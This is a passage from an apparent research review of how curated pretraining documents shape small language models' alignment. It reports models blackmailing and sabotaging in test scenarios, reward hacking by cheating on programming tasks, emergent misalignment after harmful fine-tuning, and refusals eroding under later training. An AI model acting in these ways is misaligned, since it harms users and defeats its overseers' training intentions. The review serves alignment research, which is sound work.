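The same researchers repeated the contamination test on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios that Li, Wichers and colleagues had used for model spec midtraining. This time the rest of the fine-tuning data supported the documents instead of being ambiguous. When 2% of the answers contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 32B's rate of misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When 20% of the answers contradicted the spec, the rate with the documents reached 67%, the same as for a model trained on neither the documents nor the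 examples. Qwen3 32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the answers contradicted the spec.

The documents gave more protection here than in Dispatch, since at 2% contamination they still cut misbehaviour by about half. But a small amount of bad data still raised misbehaviour fivefold. Li, Wichers and colleagues reported a much flatter curve, but it started at about 50% misbehaviour without contrary examples, so it had little room to rise. That starting point doesn't match their main result of 5%, which the repeat experiments support.

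### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning data can also be correct but incomplete. In this test, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but none depended on the weekly limit or the tie-break on deferrals. The documents covered both rules and, as described earlier, raised compliance with them by 34 percentage points in GLM-4.5-Air and 11 in the 27B Gemma model.

Even this partial success depended on examples. About half of the documents worked through a specific case, such as one in which four crews tied on voyages and waiting time, so the job went to the crew with the most deferrals. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. The effect was clearer in a separate test on the 12B model, where they removed the worked cases for every rule. After ambiguous fine-tuning,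 the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents with descriptions alone raised it only to 37%.

This is a serious limit, because developers hope such documents can cover behaviour that nobody can demonstrate. If the documents must contain demonstrations to work well, a developer still has to think of the relevant cases in advance.

#### An invented programming language

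The second setting was "Python 4", a fictional version of Python with some odd rules. Four of them appear in both the documents and the fine-tuning examples. For example, every line must end with two semicolons, and counting starts at one instead of zero. Another four appear only in the documents. For example, `AND` and `OR` must be in capitals, and large numbers need underscores, as in `12_000`. The models were Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.5-Air, and the larger models got more documents. The table shows how often the models used a rule when a question called for it, before fine-tuning on Python 4 and after training on 256 or 1,024 examples.

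| Model | Rules in the examples: before | After 1,024 | Rules only in the documents: before | After 256 | After 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 16% | 83% | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| 31B | 39% | 88% | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| 110B | 76% | 91% | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Fine-tuning taught the models the rules its examples demonstrated and made them use the other rules less, even though the examples only omitted those rules and did not contradict them. The researchers kept only solutions that ran without any warning, and a lowercase `and` would have triggered one. The 31B model used a new operator for multiplying matrices on 98% of the relevant questions before fine-tuning, 94% after 256 examples and 9% after 1,024.

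The decline was not uniform, and in some runs the models used capitals for `AND` and `OR` more often. With fine-tuning alone, the control models had no way of knowing the missing rules and almost never used them, so the 110B model's 50% is still a large gain from the documents.

With more documents and more fine-tuning, the models solved more of the coding problems, even those whose reference solutions used the missing rules. Nearly all the solutions were workarounds, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator, so the success rate was a misleading measure of whether the models were applying the rules. The researchers had at first taken the increase as a sign that they were.

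#### Reinforcement learning

The results above come from SFT. Baines and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, for which they needed a model that could already reason well. They trained the base version of a 26B Gemma 4 model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. They then trained the combined model on ambiguous Dispatch episodes, where acting on either motive earns the reward.

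With SFT on these episodes, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points according to the paper's main text, or 20 according to its full results. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and the models with and without the documents both came to prefer profit. When the model could reason first, the documents gave a moderate gain before reinforcement learning, and that gain shrank slightly during training. The model sometimes quoted the charter, used the quoted phrases to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

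Python 4 gave a slightly better result. After a short round of SFT, reinforcement learning increased a 31B model's use of the rules missing from the examples, but only to about 20%, compared with over 70% for the rules in the examples. This model had started out using hardly any of the rules, so its use of them could not have fallen much.

### Harmful advice at 6.9 billion parameters

Fine-tuning examples can contradict the documents much more seriously than a few profitable shipping decisions do. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tice and colleagues tested whether documents about well-behaved AI systems would prevent this in 6.9B models they had trained from scratch.

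They took the four main post-trained models: the ordinary one, the one without text about AI, and the two with negative or positive documents throughout training. They fine-tuned each on three datasets in turn, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take part in extreme sports. In all three datasets, a user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives a subtly harmful answer. GPT-4o scored the models' replies to open questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense.

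All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of the three datasets, and none did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on positive documents recommended total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Its misaligned choices also rose substantially on the multiple-choice questions where it had previously done well. The researchers did not run this test on the version given its documents through continued pretraining, but there is little reason to expect 500 million tokens at the end to prevent the misalignment when ten times as many throughout training did not.

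This is a harder test than Dispatch with 2% contamination, because every answer in the new data is harmful. It is also a fair test for a small open model, since anyone can fine-tune one on bad data, deliberately or by accident. Small models may be less prone to emergent misalignment in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier can often prevent it. Stopping earlier may be a more useful defence than the documents, though it requires the person doing the fine-tuning to cooperate.

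Pretraining data might still matter in larger amounts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned version of some artificial tasks, from 32.5% to 100%. On a harder task, this share affected how far misalignment spread after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. By comparison, synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the 6.9B models' training data.

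### Are the tests too harsh?

One objection to Dispatch is that its world is invented. Nothing in ordinary pretraining text supports a fictional shipping charter, whereas much of it supports honesty and opposes blackmail. Profit is a familiar motive, and the control model preferred it to the charter by 55% to 37%. This could explain why contrary examples weakened the effect of the profit documents less. The blackmail experiment partly supports the objection, because documents about real safety principles kept more of their effect. They still lost a good deal of it, so the fictional setting can't be the whole explanation.

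The post-training was also light. Instruction tuning used about a tenth of the tokens in the full Olmo 3 pipeline, and there was no preference training or reinforcement learning before the task itself. A commercial developer would add a lot of safety training, which could strengthen what the documents taught. In Anthropic's experiments, the advantage of documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But training on other goals seems to weaken it, both in Dispatch and in OpenAI's test with reasoning training, where the benefits mostly failed to carry over to realistic tasks. More post-training would therefore help only if it encouraged the same behavior as the documents.

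The best objection is that the model was right to change its behaviour. In the contaminated dataset, 8,028 examples say nothing about the clerk's motive, and the other 164 all favour profit. Suppose a clerk who cares about profit would choose the cheapest crew in such a case 95% of the time, and one who follows the charter would do so by mistake 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 19. Five examples multiply them by

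$$19^5 \approx 2.5 \text{ million}.$$

Five examples would reverse the odds even if the documents had made the charter a million times more likely than profit. On this view, it is surprising that any trace of the charter remained after 164 examples.

This objection is correct about learning, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the developer wants the model to treat a few contrary examples as errors and nothing in the training teaches it to do so. A model that ignored such examples would also be harder to correct if the documents themselves were wrong. Most of the documents' effect also disappeared in both directions when the evidence was balanced, with 10% of the examples favouring the charter, 10% favouring profit and the rest ambiguous.

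### Ties and tie-breakers

According to the argument from underspecification, documents can determine which rule a model learns when its fine-tuning examples fit several. Dispatch supports this more strongly than the cheese experiment. After identical ambiguous fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time with one set of documents and 5% with the other.

But the documents only decide between rules that the fine-tuning examples fit equally well, so examples that favor one rule can easily change the result. A developer who knows where two rules disagree can write examples for those cases. In Dispatch, 164 correct examples raised the control model's charter-following from 37% to 77% without any documents about the charter. Documents are more valuable for conflicts that nobody has foreseen, but those are also where contrary examples are most likely to get into the data unnoticed.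 The problem is worse for a small model that people download and fine-tune themselves, because they can't check their data against documents they have never seen.

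## The order and amount of curated text

After choosing a kind of text, a developer still has to decide when to train the model on it and how much to use. The closest controlled test in small models is the 1B study by Lu and colleagues. They took six copies of one OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, an open base model, and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different text. They then gave all six the same SFT and DPO. This design tests the last of the four meanings of "easier to align", less loss under later training.

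### Six copies of one checkpoint

The checkpoint came from early in the original run, after about 49 billion of roughly 4 trillion tokens, so the new text equalled about 1% of everything the model had trained on before. Two copies trained on ordinary web pages chosen by different filters. A third trained on mathematical web pages, and a fourth on textbook-style lessons written by a language model. The remaining two trained on text about alignment. One used what Lu and colleagues call normative text, which discussed how AI systems should behave and drew on OpenAI's Model Spec, writing about alignment research and surveys of users' values. The other used the safety mixture described earlier, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

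SFT used 100,000 conversations, including some safety examples. DPO used 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which the better answer is the one an AI rated higher. Training on these pairs mostly rewards helpfulness, so any loss of refusals was a side effect. Lu and colleagues ran both stages with three random seeds. They counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near its beginning. A trained classifier gave the same result for 97% to 99% of answers.

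After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. After DPO, those rates fell to about 57% and 64%. The table gives the refusal erosion from SFT to DPO on three sets of harmful requests. Protection is the web-text column minus the safety-text column. The first column shows a seventh copy that went through SFT without any extra text beforehand.

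| Harmful requests | No extra text | Web text | Safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe part) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Ordinary web text also reduced the loss, by 5.6 points on average. The safety text reduced it by almost 14 points, so comparing it only with no extra training would have overstated the effect of its content. About two-thirds of the safety text's advantage over web text comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe requests.

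In a check with one seed, DPO changed the weights of both copies by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so the safety-text copy was not simply harder to change. It also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

#### Which text protected refusals

The normative text gave almost no protection overall, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so copying stock phrases can't explain the result. The mathematical pages and the second set of web pages did not protect refusals either. Lu and colleagues conjecture that refusals based on safety reasoning and critique are harder to erode than refusals based on surface phrasing.

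The results for the textbook-style lessons don't fit that explanation well. The lessons had nothing to do with safety, yet after DPO, the refusal rate of the copy trained on them did not differ significantly from that of the copy trained on safety text. Its advantage was large on XSTest but weak on AdvBench, so Lu and colleagues call it partial. Three seeds are too few to establish that the two texts work equally well, but clear explanatory prose may account for some of the benefit, whatever its subject.

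#### Other models and other training

The safety text helped under several kinds of later training. Lu and colleagues repeated the earlier arithmetic experiment, this time using a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, both copies solved about 40% of the puzzles, but refusal had fallen by 18.2 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 in the safety-text copy. With DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the losses were smaller, at 9.1 and 6.8 points. That dataset was smaller and the run about a third as long, so there was less loss for the safety text to prevent.

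The effect was larger in the same comparison on Pythia 1B, another open model, after about 50 billion tokens. DPO lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by 25.3 points, from 84.3% to 59.0%, and the safety-text copy's by 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%. The two copies were less well matched before DPO, which makes the losses harder to compare. But the safety-text copy started lower and finished higher, so a higher starting rate does not explain its smaller loss.

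### The last text before fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on 500 million tokens of the safety text and 500 million from one of the sets of web pages, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, DPO lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When it came first, refusal fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about the same as with no safety text.

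Half a billion tokens of harmless web pages were enough to erase the protection. SFT also came after the safety text but left the protection in place. The SFT data included safety examples, which may have reinforced the safety text's effect, but the experiment doesn't test this.

For someone preparing a small model for medicine or law, the result suggests doing the specialist pretraining first and the safety text afterwards. It also suggests that users who continue pretraining an open model on their own documents could remove the protection without noticing. The result doesn't establish that later text matters more in general, because the text that came first was only 500 million tokens earlier, and neither copy of the model had safety text spread through its whole training.

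### How much text a mature model needs

The 49-billion-token checkpoint has had much less training than the models people download. To test whether this matters, Lu and colleagues gave the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The table shows the protection and the relative dose, which is the number of curated tokens divided by the number of tokens the model had already trained on.

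| Tokens before the safety text | Relative dose | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2 given above because this comparison includes test requests that overlap with the sources of the safety text. The middle figure is very uncertain. Its standard deviation across seeds is 4.5 points, so the true effect could be zero.

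Lu and colleagues conclude that the relative dose determines the size of the effect. To check this, they repeated the early-checkpoint experiment with less text. Five million tokens had almost no effect, while 50 million had a clear one. This shows that the amount matters, but it doesn't establish that the relative dose determines the effect. Fifty million tokens on the early checkpoint and 500 million on the middle one are both a relative dose of about 0.1%, yet only the early checkpoint responded clearly. Perhaps a model becomes harder to influence as it trains, whatever the dose.

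Safety text also had less room to help the mature model. The model's web-text copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it can't have lost more than about 15 points. A test with 40 billion tokens of safety text, 1% of the mature model's training, would help distinguish between these explanations, but Lu and colleagues did not run one.

#### A 1% dose for SmolLM2

If the relative dose is what matters, current small models need a great deal of text. In *SmolLM2* (2025), the company Hugging Face reports training a 1.7B model on about 11 trillion tokens. A 1% dose would be

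$$0.01 \times 11{,}000 \text{ billion} = 110 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the 500 million curated tokens that worked on the early checkpoint would be a dose of about 0.0045%, roughly a third of the dose at which protection had almost disappeared. The amount of curated text needed depends on how many tokens a model has trained on, not on its size. The 3B model in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* also trained on 11 trillion tokens, so it would need the same 110 billion.

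Computing power is not the main obstacle. Training cost grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so the 20,000 processor hours that Tice and colleagues needed for 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens imply

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1.7}{6.9} \times \frac{110}{550} \approx 990 \text{ hours},$$

or about $2,000 at $2 an hour. Writing the text would cost far more. At the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid, 110 billion tokens come to $55,000. A dose of 0.1% would cost about $5,500 for the text and $200 for the training, which a small group could afford, but the evidence that it would work on a mature model is weak.

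Repeating a smaller collection would be cheaper. The safety text contained only 219 million distinct tokens, and Lu and colleagues trained on it for 2.3 passes to reach 500 million. A single pass gave most of the protection. But reaching 110 billion tokens this way would take about 500 passes, and a model trained on the same text hundreds of times tends to memorise it.

The 1% figure should not be applied to every use of curated text. The documents about cheese changed the preferences of a finished 8B base model, and 190 million tokens about a shipping charter strongly affected finished models of 12B and above, at least until contrary examples were introduced. Those documents taught preferences and rules that conflicted little with the models' existing behavior. Preserving refusals through a training stage that weakens them seems harder.

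### Starting early or late in pretraining

Sam and colleagues trained 1.7B models from scratch on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added the SafeLM material (rewritten harmful pages, refusals and, in one set of models, harm markers). They added it from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model never got the material.

The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its answers. The models that did best with ordinary sampling differed from those that did best with SafeBeam, the search procedure that drops continuations likely to lead to a harm marker.

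| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on arithmetic | 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that a model may connect safety material to ideas it already represents well if it learns language and general knowledge beforehand, but may learn shallow rules if it gets the material immediately. The second is that SafeBeam relies on a precise link between the marker and harmful text, which longer training with the markers should improve. A simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most accurately when it used the internal activations of models trained with the markers from the start, which supports the second reason.

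Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 12.7% when the curated text was introduced at the start of training to 10.0% when it was introduced after 20% of training and 5.8% after 60%. Models that received the text early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling. For a developer who uses ordinary sampling, 20% looks like the better compromise of the two late starts.

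This experiment changes the amount of safety material along with its timing. Models train on the mixture containing this material for 600 billion tokens if they start on it at the beginning, 480 billion if they start after 20% of training, and 240 billion if they start after 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest, so the amount alone can't explain the results. The amount could still explain part of them.

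#### Why the two timing results are compatible

Lu and colleagues found that safety text had to come last, while Sam and colleagues found that starting it late often worked best. The results are compatible because the two groups changed different ends of the schedule. Sam and colleagues kept using safety text until the end of pretraining in all three models, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when it stops early.

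The studies also measured different outcomes. Sam and colleagues measured how often a model produced harmful content, including under attack. Lu and colleagues started with model copies that refused equally often and measured how many refusals each lost during a specific training stage. Both studies are consistent with training on general text first, then introducing safety material and continuing it to the end of pretraining.

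Someone who continues training from a finished checkpoint can follow only the last part of that schedule, and with far less text. Even starting at 60% left 240 billion tokens, almost 500 times as many as Lu and colleagues used. Tice and colleagues report more encouraging results for late additions. Documents added only in the last tenth of base training captured most of the benefit. After post-training, this was true only with the helpful, honest and harmless system prompt, and about half the benefit remained without it.

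### Using the fine-tuning data during pretraining

Developers could also mix some of the later fine-tuning data into pretraining. As described earlier, Feng and colleagues found that this hardly changed a model's performance right after post-training but reduced how much of that performance it lost in the next stage. However, models with early exposure had seen more of the data in total, so the benefit might have come from the extra exposure rather than the timing.

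To rule this out, Feng and colleagues trained 135M models on a collection of text about music, using each text exactly once and varying how much went into pretraining and how much into post-training. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Moving music text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, because less data was left for that stage, but better at music after the chemistry fine-tuning. A developer who tests a model only at release would therefore choose a schedule that leaves it worse at music after further fine-tuning.

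#### A simple explanation

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a network of two layers and no nonlinear steps. In such a network, the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, $s = ab$. Suppose that the music data call for a strength of $\beta$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - \beta)^2$, each training step changes the weights by amounts proportional to

$$\Delta a \propto b(\beta - ab), \qquad \Delta b \propto a(\beta - ab).$$

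If both weights are zero, training changes neither, and the feature never grows. Pretraining on general text leaves music-only features at or near zero. Post-training then has to improve the model's music by altering features that it also uses for other subjects, and the chemistry stage alters those again. A small amount of music in pretraining lets the music-only features grow. Training on chemistry does not change them because chemistry text does not activate them.

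This could explain why two models with the same scores after SFT can respond differently to further training, as the copies in the study by Lu and colleagues did. It fits their order test less well, because a later block of web pages erased the protection. If the safety text had built separate features, most of them should have remained intact.

#### Evidence from instruction data and a 7B model

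Results were mixed for instruction data, which is closer to alignment than music is. In a 1B model, early exposure to the Tülu 3 data, a mixture that includes conversations and safety examples, improved the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old one. Early exposure to FLAN, an older collection of instruction tasks, did not noticeably improve it.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the public OLMo 2 7B model. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting the answers in its earlier SFT examples. Among examples that the SFT version had predicted equally well, it forgot those already familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others. This is only a correlation, since familiar examples may differ in other ways. If familiarity does cause the difference, continued pretraining on text that resembles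 the later safety examples should help the model retain them longer. These experiments measured prediction loss after supervised training, and none tested refusals, DPO or reinforcement learning.

#### Small collections do better late

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) studied how much specialist data to mix into pretraining and when. They trained 1B models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% drawn from a 300-million-token collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs, then fine-tuned each model on the same collection. Including the collection from the start lowered the final loss on its subject by 0.8% to 2.0%. For music, a model pretrained with the collection needed 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match one trained on it only in fine-tuning. The gains were largest for subjects that are rare on the web.

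The best share of music fell as pretraining became longer. With under 30 billion tokens of pretraining, a 10% share worked best, but that model soon began to memorise the collection, and after about 240 billion tokens a 2% share was best. Models tolerated many more repetitions of the music when it was mixed with other text than when they were fine-tuned on it. At a 5% share, the model went through the music about 33 times during pretraining and still benefited. A 1% dose of the existing safety text in SmolLM2 would require 500 passes, which is far more than this.

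Baek and colleagues advise introducing specialist data as early as possible, but in their own results, small collections worked better when introduced late. With only 30 million tokens of music, models did better when pretrained on general text for 180 billion tokens and then on 1% music for the last 20 billion. Baek and colleagues attribute the poor results of starting early to repetition. Repetition can't be the whole reason, because the late schedule also beat one that used 0.1% music throughout, and both schedules included 200 million tokens of music in total, or about seven passes through the collection.

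Baek and colleagues tested 30 million and 300 million tokens. A typical collection of curated safety text falls between those sizes, so their results don't clearly favour either schedule for it. But the results suggest that a small team with a small collection and a finished checkpoint loses less by starting late than the paper's general advice implies.

### Why starting points can matter in reinforcement learning

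A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, so the training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. Curated text could affect the result by changing how often the model shows each behaviour before this training starts. Geodesic, the Cambridge organisation behind the 6.9B study, has illustrated this with a toy model.

Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly or cheat. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 because some fail, and cheating always earns 1. If the model cheats with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.8 + 0.2p$. Cheating earns $0.2(1-p)$ more than that average, and honest attempts earn $0.2p$ less.

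Each training step changes the model's score for an action in proportion to how often it takes the action times how far the reward is from average. Cheating's score therefore rises by $0.2p(1-p)$, and honesty's falls by the same amount. If $L$ is the difference between the scores and $g$ is the difference in reward, here 0.2, then in suitable units of time

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2g\,p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is 50%, the product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. When $p$ is 1%, it is about 0.01, so the model learns to cheat 25 times more slowly. Solving the equation shows that a model that starts out cheating 1% of the time needs about eight times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. A low starting rate delays cheating, but with enough training the model still learns to take the action with the higher reward.

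Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited number of answers. If the model writes eight answers to a problem and cheats 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that it cheats in none of them, and it then learns nothing about cheating from that problem. An unlucky early sample can instead make cheating rise rapidly.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation of the same form to the training of a real language model. A behaviour's share after SFT helped predict its share after reinforcement learning, but some shares changed dramatically. Combining the starting share with the behaviour's reward advantage predicted these changes more accurately. The developers fitted the equation's one unknown constant on a single run and reused it for others.

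#### When the reward can't tell two behaviours apart

The starting point has a more lasting effect when two behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose a model fails a task 80% of the time, solves it out of a wish to help 15% of the time, and solves it only to get the reward 5% of the time. Success earns 1 whatever the motive, and failure earns 0. Both motives therefore have the same advantage, but the more common one gets three times as large an update. By the time failures have fallen to 5%, the helpful motive accounts for about 90% of attempts and the other still for about 5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 3:1 to almost 18:1. If the starting shares were reversed, the reward-seeking motive would become dominant by the same margin, and scores on the training task would be identical.

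Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours keeps gaining on the other in this kind of model. They also built language models containing a mixture of behaviours, and could control how these models failed to generalise after reinforcement learning. The demonstrations are artificial, and Geodesic warns that its toy model doesn't prove that ordinary language models learn this way.

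The toy model does not explain the arithmetic result of Lu and colleagues either. Their two copies refused harmful requests about equally often before reinforcement learning, so they would start at the same point in the toy model. The arithmetic problems also gave neither copy any reward for refusing or complying. The copies must therefore differ in how their weights respond to training on other tasks, which the toy model leaves out because it keeps a separate score for each action.

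Stronger reinforcement learning can also outweigh the benefits of a good starting point. In the o4-mini-sized model that OpenAI tested, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did on every test far from the documents' subject. Geodesic Research considers it largely untested whether a good starting point lasts, and is now putting large open base models through midtraining, SFT and reinforcement learning on agentic tasks to measure this.

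## Catastrophic forgetting and how to limit it

In the order test by Lu and colleagues, half a billion tokens of harmless web pages erased the protection that safety text had given a 1B model. Catastrophic forgetting can undermine continued pretraining in three ways. The curated text can damage the model's general abilities, it can damage any existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can remove what the curated text taught.

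### Why new training damages old behaviour

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on something the model already does well, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the old and new losses. A training step on new text moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the old loss becomes

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}.$$

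In most cases, whether a training step on the new task causes forgetting depends on the dot product of the old and new tasks' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the step improves both tasks. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the loss on the old task rises.

The last term, in which $H$ is the curvature of the old loss, matters when a model has finished learning the old task. The gradient of the old loss is then close to zero, so the middle term almost vanishes. But the weights are near a minimum of the old loss, so a step in almost any direction increases that loss. New text can therefore cause forgetting even if nothing in it contradicts the old text.

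### General ability

Benchmark averages are a poor measure of forgetting, because a model can forget some facts while it learns others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. They then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. With $k$ answer options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, that share is

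$$\frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1}.$$

A model that scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after training would lose about 5% of its answers this way by chance.

They applied the measure to Qwen2.5 base models that the developers had trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. The third column below shows the number of forgotten questions divided by the number the original model could answer without guessing.

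| Specialised model | Forgotten | Share of known answers | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 3B | 6.8% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Code, 7B | 7.6% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Code, 14B | 8.0% | 11% | 4.2% |
| Code, 32B | 6.4% | 9% | 5.1% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 12.9% | 21% | 6.3% |

Larger models forgot a slightly smaller share of their knowledge, but the subject of the new text mattered more than model size. At 7B, the mathematics model forgot the answers to 20% of liberal arts questions, and the code model forgot 7%. Some of this forgetting is a change in how the models respond rather than a loss of knowledge. For example, a code model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue writing code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

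The 7B code model forgot 7.6% of the questions, but its overall accuracy, corrected for guessing, fell by less than three points. In the 6.9B study by Tice and colleagues, average benchmark scores fell by two to four points, and these averages could also hide larger changes. However, a few hundred million tokens of curated text should cause less forgetting than the web-scale collections used to train the Qwen models.

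A very small model has fewer capabilities to lose. After training on a billion tokens of educational web pages, Faroz's 125M model improved from 38.2% to 41.1% on a test of everyday inference and fell from 52.4% to 50.8% on a test about pronouns, where guessing gives 50%. Its general knowledge score rose from 23.0% to 24.9%, which Faroz reports as an 8.1% gain, but this is still no better than guessing.

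### Existing safety behaviour

*Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024) gave an early warning about training aligned models on documents. Li and Lee trained Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training, on 1 billion tokens of ordinary Traditional Chinese text. The model kept its general knowledge, and its score on one English test rose from 46.6% to 49.1%. But its toxic output on Chinese prompts rose from 0.22% to 5.74%, and its answers became very repetitive. Toxicity in English hardly changed.

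The original model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, whereas the retrained one answered 84% in Chinese. Some of the increase in toxicity may therefore come from the switch to a language that the safety training covered less well. Li and Lee also scored the Chinese text with a classifier from an English benchmark, so the exact rate is uncertain. The retrained model was still much less toxic than the Llama 2 7B base model (24.8%).

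More recent studies of domain adaptation found larger losses, though they used supervised fine-tuning instead of next-token training on documents. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples each. Its combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while its general knowledge score fell by little more than a point. Mistral 7B Instruct's combined score fell from 88.7 to 39.2. The starting scores look high. To reach 91.4, Llama 2 would need at least 74% on the truthfulness test, but Li and Lee measured 44.6% for the same model, perhaps with a different scoring method.

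Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) confirmed the direction of the result with a simpler measure in *Unforgotten Safety*. They safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on a harmless task. Harmful requests succeeded 66.0% of the time after fine-tuning on 5,000 arithmetic problems and 46.4% after 10,000 programming tasks, but only 6.2% after sentiment labels for film reviews.

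These results favour starting from a base model, which has no trained refusals to lose, if the developer can run post-training afterwards. However, a small team's post-training may be worse than the original developer's. A team that has to start from an instruction-tuned model should measure refusals before and after training on the documents, and mix safety examples into the training data. It could also train the base model on the documents and add the change in weights to the instruction-tuned version. Baines and colleagues did this with a 26B model but did not test whether it preserves refusals.

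### What the curated text taught

When continued pretraining starts from a base model, later training can weaken the effect of the documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured how quickly that effect can fade. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B consider animal welfare, and compared training on about 2,500 synthetic documents with training on a similar number of questions and compassionate answers.

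The documents were written as memos, research abstracts and news stories. They presented concern for animal welfare as routine for competent institutions and well-trained AI systems, and contained no instructions to care about animals. In one memo to a city planning commission, for example, planning that considered animal welfare had led to fewer displaced foxes and more pollinators.

The test had 26 questions, many of which don't mention animal welfare. In one, a farmer asks for help scheduling a pesticide spray across 1,200 acres, and a good answer points out the harm to animals even though the farmer didn't ask about it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

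| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to nothing measurable, even though the later fine-tuning used a quarter of the learning rate.

The model with the initial lead trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million, so its lead is weak evidence about documents as a format. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and may have favoured its own style. Training on documents by two other language models led to lower scores from the same grader.

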